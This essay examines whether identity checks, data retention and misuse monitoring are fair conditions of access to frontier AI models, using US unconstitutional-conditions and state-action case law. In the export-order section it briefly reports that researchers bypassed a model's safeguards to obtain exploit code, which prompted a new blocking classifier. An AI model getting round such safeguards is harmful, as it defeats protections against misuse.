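# Identity Checks and Monitoring as Conditions of Access to Frontier AI Models

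## What do AI providers require of users, and what is an unconstitutional condition?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that run them, known as providers, decide who may use them. In the first years of public chatbots, providers asked for little more than an email address, often a phone number, and a card for paid plans. Since 2025, some of them have added further conditions of access, which are things a user must disclose, accept or do before using a model or one of its capabilities. A user may have to show a passport, let the provider store conversations, or accept that software and sometimes people will examine how they use the model. US courts developed a body of constitutional rules, called the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, for similar conditions that government attaches to the benefits it provides.

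Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which drew on a report by the news outlet Meduza, describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who paid for Claude, the AI assistant of the US company Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic asked this subscriber to verify their identity. The subscriber submitted a Russian passport and immediately found the account suspended, two days after the subscription payment had gone through. Anthropic officially offers Claude in New Zealand. Holders of Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

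The public evidence does not establish why the subscriber lost the account. The description of events comes from a Reddit post, Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension, and Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. But the case shows that a demand for identification is separate from the decision about access that follows. The subscriber provided a passport as Anthropic required and still lost access without explanation, after a decision by a person or an automated system that may or may not have relied on the passport's contents.

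Whether a provider can fairly require identification, stored conversations or monitoring as a condition of using its model depends a good deal on exactly what it asks for and from whom.

### Three routes to a model

Most people use AI models through a provider's own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers use the application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get output back. Companies that already rent computing from a cloud firm can often buy access to the same models there, as Amazon's customers do through its Bedrock service.

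Conditions depend more on the user's account and contract than on the model, so two people using the same model may face quite different ones. For example, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes in its July 2026 privacy policy apply only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform.

Customers who buy through a reseller may still have to pass the provider's own checks, though. A company that wants OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity access on Bedrock, for example, still needs OpenAI's approval. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, OpenAI has also required review and approval since 20 November 2026 for anyone running a service that lets other people use its models directly. An app that builds a model into its own features does not need approval on that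 ground alone, so a person can still use a frontier model inside another company's product without going through the provider's identity check.

### Five kinds of condition

Identity verification checks that a user is a particular real person or organisation, usually by government document and live selfie. With a declared purpose, the user states what they want the model for and the provider decides whether that is acceptable. Combining the two with some screening of who the customer is comes close to the know-your-customer (KYC) check that banks must perform.

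Data retention is the storage of prompts and model outputs for a set period after the provider answers a request. Some business customers negotiate contracts for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it keeps consumer chats for five years if the user agrees to let the company train on them, which the user can refuse. Anthropic has also made 30-day retention a condition of access, so a customer who refuses it cannot use the model.

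The remaining two kinds are both forms of monitoring, one automated and one done by people. In automated monitoring, software called a classifier scores prompts and outputs for signs of misuse, and it can do so for every user at once. In human review, a person reads what the software has flagged. A user in Georgia reported receiving a message from Anthropic that described both steps, though Tech Times UK could not establish whether it was authentic. According to the message, automated systems had detected "a large number of signals", and a team had then reviewed them before Anthropic revoked access.

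These conditions depend on one another. Human review after the fact requires the provider to retain conversations for at least some time. Without identity verification, monitoring can identify only an account, and a banned user can quickly open another. This is probably why providers tend to introduce the conditions together, but it also makes them hard to judge, since a good reason for one may not justify the rest. The conditions also differ in timing, since a passport check happens once, before the person gets access, while monitoring continues for as long as they use the service.

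### OpenAI: from checking organisations to vetting defenders

OpenAI began with its API, introducing a verification process for organisations in April 2025. It justified the process by pointing to "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that the rules at the time required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

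The process has since grown from an ID check into something much closer to KYC. Under the current terms in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for identity verification, business verification or both before it opens certain products, features or models. Identity verification requires an original physical document and, if OpenAI requests it, a selfie. Business verification may cover a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number, official documents and information about the organisation's activities or intended use of OpenAI, and the review may include compliance or risk screening. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after multiple attempts.

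An organisation that fails OpenAI's identity check, or never attempts it, keeps the access it already has, but OpenAI will not manually override a result or give further details about a decision.

The more demanding scheme is for cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI launched a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company turned to identity. Somebody who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be about to fix the code or break into it. Refusing the request would fail a defender, but helping could assist an attacker. Reading the prompt more carefully won't resolve this, so OpenAI looks at who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change in April as a move away from restricting what models can do and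 towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned at that point to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

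According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, individuals can apply only for Blue, and Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. An individual who completes the vetting therefore gains half a percentage point on that test. This figure somewhat understates Blue's benefit, which is mainly to remove screening that blocks routine defensive work, something the test doesn't measure. But it suggests that the heaviest personal checks are not closely matched to the most dangerous capabilities.

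On the individual route, applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must also switch on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and emailed codes, and register at least one physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy off it. The identity check begins only after these steps. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check runs through Persona, an outside verification company, and consists of a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and what OpenAI calls trust signals, such as the health of the user's device.

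OpenAI announced that the hardware key rule would take effect on 1 September 2026, though its current guidance gives existing individual members until 1 October. The rule makes it much harder to steal a verified user's credentials, a risk that critics had noticed early. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that verifying accounts was not enough because criminals would hijack the credential of someone who had passed.

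Organisations applying through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form must provide identification and describe their professional use case, and must be willing to supply more information before and after joining. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Members also accept monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI handles data-retention settings separately, except that customers with ZDR must set up an additional arrangement, which it calls Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

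A person who declines these requirements can still use ChatGPT at the standard level, as can people in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, who have no way to qualify. Someone who later loses approval keeps their account and old chats. Support staff cannot reverse a verification decision. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification system, after which it removed access from the affected Blue members and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

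### Anthropic: a prompt that any consumer might see

Anthropic's identity checks differ in that they are mostly not an entrance requirement for one special programme. Anthropic introduced them on a limited basis in April 2026 and has only loosely described what triggers them. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists access to "certain capabilities", routine platform integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. A user who gets the prompt must have an unexpired physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to hand, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

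Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 added a clause on "Verification Data", which Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reproduces. Depending on the method, Anthropic may collect an image of the user's identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, the result of the check, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face that some jurisdictions class as biometric data. The clause may have changed since then, as *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to company policies, lists a further revision on 12 September that added eleven sentences and modified two.

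Persona also holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic's checks. Anthropic is the data controller, which means it decides how the data is used and how long it is kept, and its staff can view records on Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the material and not to share it with anyone else unless valid legal process requires it. Its general privacy policy allows more sharing. In the July text that ConductAtlas compares with the earlier version, Anthropic may share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or enforce its own terms, among other purposes. Anthropic may intend the narrower promise to govern the ID and selfie, but a user who reads both documents can't be sure.

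Anthropic's help page describes a broader use of identity checks than its spokesperson Michael Aciman did in June. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports his statement that the check applies only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and that it gives them a way to appeal. If those are the only users affected, the check helps them, since the alternative might be a ban. But the help page also includes "routine" integrity checks and prompts that appear when someone opens a particular capability, and neither is an appeal. The published facts don't establish whether the subscriber in New Zealand had a flag on the account before the prompt appeared.

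It is also unclear what access users keep if they refuse verification. The policy refers to users who "choose" to verify, and Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* also reports that consumers can refuse. Anthropic's help page explains how to retry a failed check and appeal a ban, but unlike OpenAI's rules, it does not describe a standard tier to which users return if they refuse.

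In June 2026 a US export control directive barred foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The episode complicates the case against ID checks, because a provider that doesn't know who its users are may have to shut out all of them when the law requires it to shut out some.

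The three schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Who meets it | What the user hands over | Who holds it | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Organisations that want certain models or features | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie; business records where OpenAI asks for them | OpenAI's help article names no outside holder | Existing access |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individual route | Adults on a paid plan who want fewer refusals in security work | Government ID, KYC details, device signals; a registered hardware key | Persona runs the checks | ChatGPT at the standard level |
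| Anthropic identity verification | Users who receive a prompt | Physical ID, sometimes a live selfie | Persona, with Anthropic as data controller | Retries and an appeal form; no stated fallback tier |

Other large providers have controlled access differently, at least in the business market. In April 2025, IT Brew compared OpenAI's new organisation check with the approach of Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and ties access to Entra ID, the system many employers already use to manage staff logins. Google offered administrator controls for its Gemini app. In both cases the employer decides which of its staff may use the model. The comparison may be out of date, since this market changes quickly, and it concerns workplace accounts, so it shows only that passport scans were not the universal method at the time.

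### Speiser, Perry and the rule about benefits

American courts have spent decades on similar bargains offered by government. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine limits when government may make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. Courts still uphold many such conditions. The doctrine binds government, so it applies to a private company only where there is state action, meaning conduct legally attributable to government. The cases are useful here mainly for their reasoning.

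In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court considered a property tax exemption that California gave to veterans. To claim it, a veteran had to sign a declaration that he did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government or support for a foreign power in hostilities against the United States. The tax assessor denied the exemption to Lawrence Speiser, a veteran of the Second World War, solely because he refused to sign.

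California's lawyers argued that the exemption was a privilege or bounty, so withholding it did not infringe anyone's freedom of speech. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, rejected this. He reasoned that denying people the exemption because of what they say in effect penalises them for saying it, and deters them just as a fine would.

The actual ground of decision was narrower than accounts of the case often suggest. The Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people who engaged in criminal advocacy, but it rejected the procedure for identifying them. The assessor could question a signed declaration, and the taxpayer then had to prove that his speech was lawful. Brennan reasoned that a person who bears that burden will keep quiet about things he has every right to say. That part of *Speiser* may be the more interesting one for AI access. An applicant to Daybreak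 also has to persuade somebody that their intended use is lawful, and a researcher with an unusual but legitimate project might well decide not to apply.

*Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) stated the principle more generally. Robert Sindermann had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the state legislature and publicly opposed the college's governing board on whether the college should become a four-year institution. In 1969 the board did not renew his contract, gave him no hearing, and issued a press release accusing him of insubordination.

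Sindermann had no formal tenure, and his contract did not require the college to have a reason for letting him go. The Court held that this did not defeat his claim. Even where a person has no right to a benefit, "there are some reasons upon which the government may not rely" for denying it, and protected speech is one of them. Otherwise the government could use the benefit to get a result that it could not command directly. The Court held that Sindermann was entitled to try to prove that the board had punished him for his criticism, but it did not find that the board had done so.

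### Why can't the giver set the terms?

This is odd because California had no duty to give veterans a tax break, and Speiser would have had no complaint if the state had abolished the exemption for everyone. On one view, the greater power includes the lesser, so a state that may abolish an exemption may also keep it only for those who accept a condition. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, gave this argument its most famous form in 1892, when a policeman dismissed over his political activity asked for his job back. Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics, but he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

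The argument is strong because a conditional offer gives a person one more option than no offer would, and the person can always turn it down. It is hard to see how an extra option could violate anyone's rights. Providers of AI models can make much the same argument, with fewer complications, because nobody has a constitutional right to use a chatbot.

One reply is to look at who bears the loss. Suppose the exemption is worth $50 a year. If California abolishes it, every veteran loses $50 and no one has a reason to change what they say. If California keeps it and adds the declaration, the only veterans who lose $50 are those who speak in the disfavoured way or won't sign. The state is more generous on average in the second case, but it has put a price on certain speech, which abolition would not have done. So the "lesser" power to add a condition isn't really a smaller portion of the greater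 power to abolish the exemption, because it has a different effect.

Another worry is that government hands out licences, jobs, pensions, permits and school places, and few people can get by without any of them. If officials could attach any condition they liked to each, they could, through one benefit after another, get people to give up most of the rights that the constitution forbids government to take away.

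Some conditions are clearly acceptable, and neither reply shows otherwise. A state may require a photograph for a driving licence. An intelligence agency may require its employees to keep their work secret, even though that restricts their speech. The replies explain why a condition can be wrong even when a flat refusal would not be, but they don't establish which conditions are wrong. Courts and scholars have relied on three tests to decide that.

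Coercion is pressure that makes a person's agreement to a condition unfree. It is usually judged against a baseline, which is the position the person has or is entitled to before the proposal. Germaneness requires that a condition be connected to the reason for which access could be refused. Proportionality requires that a condition demand no more than the risk it addresses can justify.

Courts apply these very unevenly. In *Perry*, the Court didn't expressly use any of them; it considered whether the board acted because of protected speech. In June 1987 the Supreme Court decided two cases about conditions within three days of each other. In *South Dakota v. Dole* it let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, accepting a fairly loose link between drinking ages and road safety. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* it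 struck down a condition in a building permit that required the owners of a beach house to let the public walk across their land. The commission's concern was that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, and a public path did nothing to fix that. A later land case, *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between the condition and the harm. Judges have never generally imposed that requirement on conditions attached to public jobs, grants or welfare. The strictness of the test has depended heavily on which right was at stake and what kind of benefit the government was offering.

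## Does the doctrine apply to a private AI company?

The doctrine usually doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, because they are private companies. A user who thinks a passport check is unfair can complain, leave, or look for a statute that forbids it, but normally has no constitutional claim. The exceptions matter more than they used to, because in the summer of 2026 the US government took a direct part in deciding who could use both companies' newest models.

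### The state action rule

The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York law requires cable companies to reserve some channels for members of the public, and New York City chose a private non-profit to run those channels in Manhattan. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film criticising the non-profit, which broadcast it and later suspended them both from its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost 5–4. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion listed three situations in which a private body can count as the state: it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, government compels it to act, or it acts jointly with government. The majority held that running channels on which other people speak met none of these conditions, even though the city had picked the operator and state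 law required it to accept programmes first-come, first-served.

An AI provider enforcing its own terms is much further from the state than the non-profit in *Halleck* was, since no city chose Anthropic, for example, to run Claude. The dissenters in that case thought the non-profit had taken the city's place by agreeing to run a public forum for it. Even their reasoning would not cover a company that built its own product and sells it.

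People's dependence on a service does not make its provider a state actor either. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company cut off Catherine Jackson's supply, and she complained that she had received no proper notice or hearing. The Court treated the disconnection as a private act, even though the state regulated the company closely, the company had a near-monopoly in its area, and few services are harder to live without than electricity.

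People who want the Constitution to cover large platforms tend to cite *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile. Alabama convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespass for handing out religious literature on the pavement near the post office without the company's permission. The Court reversed the conviction because the town worked like any other town and the public used it as one. After some wavering, the Court refused to extend the case to shopping centres in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976). A federal appeals court also refused to extend it to YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), despite the site's enormous audience. A model provider does not run streets or a police force, so *Marsh* probably does not help its users.

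### How a company's demand can become the government's

A private decision can still count as the government's, but only if the government used coercive power or gave "significant encouragement, either overt or covert". Approving of the decision afterwards is not enough. This test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the usual starting point. Nursing homes in New York had decided that certain patients no longer needed so much care and should move to cheaper facilities. The state paid the medical bills of more than 90% of the homes' patients, required the homes to review whether each patient still needed to be there, and cut benefits to match the result. But the Court held that the decisions belonged to the homes, because doctors had made them using medical standards that the state did not set.

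An official's praise for Anthropic's passport checks would not make them state action. If a regulation orders a company to verify its customers, however, the verification is state action, whatever the terms of service call it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a rule, which would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The same test applies to the department's November 2026 interim rule on AI chips, which is the subject of *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). A data centre's customer checks are state action if such a rule requires them, but not if the operator adds them for its own reasons.

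*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) deals with the harder case in which government permits a private check without ordering it. Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples after serious accidents, but let them choose whether to test after lesser incidents, such as certain breaches of safety rules. The Court rejected the argument that the optional tests were private. The federal rules overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented the tests, forbade the railways to bargain away the power to test, gave officials a right to the results, and required that workers who refused a test be taken off the job. The Court therefore treated the tests as the government's, but upheld them as reasonable.

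Showing state action only makes the Constitution apply, and the condition may well be upheld. Similarly, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that required banks to identify customers and keep copies of their records.

The closest precedent for monitoring of AI use is probably *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), from a federal appeals court. AOL, the internet company, automatically scanned its customers' emails for known images of child abuse. Federal law required it to report what it found, and the defendant compared this with *Skinner*. The court rejected the comparison because the law did not require AOL to scan. An AI provider that scans conversations for its own reasons and passes some of them to the police is in a similar position. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify officials quickly of significant misuse patterns, but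 that promise alone would probably not make its automated scanning a government search.

Officials can also get businesses to do what they want without a rule. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission couldn't ban books, but in its letters it thanked distributors for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The distributor in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) stopped selling the listed books. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was state censorship because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from public officers.

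*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same reasoning to insurance. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easier on unrelated infractions if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed. In both cases, the plaintiffs were not the businesses that officials had pressured. This matters for AI because a provider may prefer to stay on good terms with the government, while the customers it excludes have reason to object.

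It is hard to prove that government pressure caused a private company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The record contained many angry messages from the White House, but the Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Each plaintiff needed to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's treatment of that plaintiff's posts. Someone who loses a Claude account after an identity check would face the same problem, probably with less evidence, since providers rarely explain such decisions.

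### The export order of June 2026

The US government explicitly compelled Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not check nationality.

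Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but it published the list of models it had tried. The government's reasons are known mostly from the legal grounds it cited. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence, partly because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. The law firm thought the risk had some basis in the public record, given the models' reported abilities. It found no precedent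 for a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide, and noted that the Commerce Department had for years treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. Four days later it dropped the rule for both models, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Access returned on 1 July.

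The order was state action on any view, but it excluded people and didn't require Anthropic to inspect anyone's passport. Anthropic could comply by sorting its users by citizenship or by shutting all of them out. It shut them all out, so nobody was ever offered Fable in return for proof of citizenship. If Anthropic had checked passports to comply, users in the United States would have had a fairly strong argument that the checks were attributable to the government, because the order left no other way to keep the service open. Businesses that had built the models into their own tools faced the same choice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to work out which of their foreign staff could reach the models, directly or through automated systems.

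The dates suggest that Anthropic's identity rules did not come out of this episode. The privacy policy that introduced the clause on "Verification Data" took effect on 8 July, a week after the models came back, but the copy held by ConductAtlas gives its publication date as 8 June. The service captured the text just after midnight UTC on 9 June, more than three days before the order. Anthropic had also begun limited identity checks in April, and had attached 30-day data retention to Fable before the government stepped in. Earlier, informal influence is still possible, since Anthropic worked closely with officials on AI security that spring, and the order may have affected how the company has used the clause since. Under the *Murthy* standard, however, gaps in the evidence count against the user.

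Many of the people shut out could not have relied on the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under it. The Russian subscriber in New Zealand would have no constitutional claim even with written proof that Washington had ordered the suspension, though a foreign student in Boston might. In the customer lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. That argument does not require the user to have constitutional rights.

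### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI's case is less clear, but it may be the better guide to how government will shape access. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved each company's participation, and that OpenAI had not expected such a severe limit. OpenAI's announcement used softer language, saying that it had "shared" the participants with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

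Only receiving a list of names would not be state action under *Blum*, but an official who strikes names off the list has chosen who gets access, even if OpenAI sends the rejection.

When OpenAI announced in early July that it was making the model available to everyone, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said all testing and meetings were voluntary and cited Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June.

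The order's text supports the official up to a point. Printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directs officials to determine which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Another clause says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order the same way and treats the possibility that developers will decline as one of the order's weaknesses.

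Critics answer that no company would refuse a request from an agency that has just shut down a competitor. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export order an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The think tank is a long-standing opponent of this administration, and it goes too far in suggesting that the government punished Anthropic for ignoring a request. As far as is known, the order followed a reported security flaw, and the think tank itself acknowledges that the order may have been legitimate. Still, there can be a threat in the *Bantam Books* sense even if the earlier action was proper. The company must have understood what might happen if it refused, and OpenAI very likely did.

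Lutnick's own words partly support the critics. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 needed a licence at the time, so "approve" was a natural word to use, and it doesn't contradict the White House on GPT-5.6, which never needed one. But it is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

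A customer left off the list would have had better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* that the government caused the harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the limited preview came at the government's request and replaced the open launch the company had planned. A threat would have been harder to show, because no report describes one and OpenAI presented the step as its best route to a wider release. Even with proof of a threat, the customer would need to name a constitutional right that the selection had burdened. *Perry* would cover the case almost exactly if officials had passed over a company because of its politics, but probably not if they had done so because its security was poor.

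A clause of the executive order raises a more lasting issue. It invites developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. Choosing customers together looks like the joint action described in *Halleck*, even if every company takes part willingly. If officials insist that partners accept identity checks or logging, the unconstitutional conditions doctrine could apply to those terms. It is hard to know whether they do, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. A company that a provider turns away cannot tell whether an official influenced the decision.

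### What the courts made of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

No reported ruling has applied the doctrine to these access decisions. The courts came closest in a dispute where the government was Anthropic's customer. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the department labelled it a supply chain risk and the president told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

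This resembles an unconstitutional condition, since the government withheld a benefit from someone who would not agree to a term. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's foundation argued in a supporting brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that the government had imposed "Unconstitutional Conditions Outside Relevant Contracting" (TPAF, 2026). In an earlier round of the *Open Society* litigation, in 2013, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may decide what its money pays for, but not that it may use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere.

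The courts decided the matter on other grounds and reached opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, treated the case as government retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. The judge accepted that the department could choose its supplier. But the measures went well beyond ending a contract, since one of them purported to stop any military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, and she regarded that as an exercise of sovereign power. She cited *Vullo* for the point that pressure on business relationships can be an attack on speech.

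On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a case about a separate designation under a different statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had excluded Anthropic for "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for its support of AI regulation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also records the finding that the Secretary had not crossed any constitutional limit. On this reasoning, the refusal was only a business disagreement. A court that used the unconstitutional conditions doctrine would also have had to ask whether the term demanded something the government had no right to demand.

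Both judgments concern what government may require of a provider, so neither directly helps a user who objects to what the provider itself requires.

### Should private power face the same tests?

Even if the law rarely reaches a provider's own terms, the doctrine may still be a good guide to whether those terms are fair. The best argument for using it this way comes from Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer at Columbia University. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he argued that the line between public force and private bargaining is much less sharp than people suppose. Nobody forces a worker with no land or savings to work in a particular factory. But the law forbids her to take food that belongs to others, so she needs money, and to get it she must accept some employer's terms. The employer's bargaining power therefore depends on property law, which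 the state enforces. Hale concluded that such a bargain involves coercion and that the state contributes to it.

A provider's position is similar. Anthropic can ask for a passport because it can keep people out, and it can keep them out partly because the law protects trade secrets and makes it a crime to break into computers. The state therefore indirectly supports the company's power to exclude a subscriber who refuses the check.

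Hale's argument covers nearly everything, since even the price of bread is coercive in his sense. He accepted this and did not think coercion was always wrong. He argued that lawmakers cannot avoid choosing which kinds to allow. His argument is therefore a reason to examine the conditions private companies set, but it provides no way to tell good conditions from bad ones.

In *Internet Giants as Quasi-Governmental Actors and the Limits of Contractual Consent* (2015), Nancy Kim and Jeremy Telman argued that large internet companies use click-through contracts to exercise something like governmental power, and that the law should demand more exacting consent before companies use private information. They wrote after Edward Snowden had revealed how far US surveillance relied on data that private companies had already collected. Users had in theory agreed to the collection by clicking through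 the contracts, but few could have known where their data would go. The argument applies with some force to AI providers, which may hold a passport scan alongside months of a person's conversations.

There are serious objections to applying the doctrine to a private company. Justice Kavanaugh defended the state action rule in *Halleck* as a protection for private freedom, and he had a point. A Catholic publisher, unlike a government printing office, may turn down an atheist's manuscript. If private bodies had to be as neutral as the state, private life would lose much of its variety. Providers also have rights. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms can be engaged in expression when they select and arrange other people's speech. How far that extends to AI models is unsettled, though, and calling a passport check expression seems a stretch. The other common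 defence is that a customer can often go to a competitor, while a citizen cannot easily change governments.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance. That refusal was itself a condition of access, imposed by a private company on a customer that badly wanted the product. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was entitled to insist on it is relying on a provider's freedom to choose its terms, and can't consistently deny that freedom when the customer is an individual. The two cases can still be distinguished by the content of the condition and the bargaining power of the customer. The Pentagon had lawyers and other suppliers, while a subscriber whose account has just been frozen has no negotiator and often gets no explanation.

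This suggests applying only parts of the doctrine to a private company. Proportionality transfers most easily, because the harm of handing over too much information does not depend on who asked for it. A stolen passport scan is as useful to a fraudster whether it came from a ministry or a start-up. The concern in *Speiser* about who bears the burden of proof transfers for the same reason.

The germaneness test needs adjusting for private companies. Government must act for public purposes, so a court can check whether a condition relates to one of them. But a company may refuse customers for almost any lawful reason, including profit, and if profit counts, nearly every condition is germane. The test is therefore useful only if it judges a condition against the reason the provider has given. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly defend their stricter checks as protection against misuse, so it is fair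 to judge the checks against that purpose.

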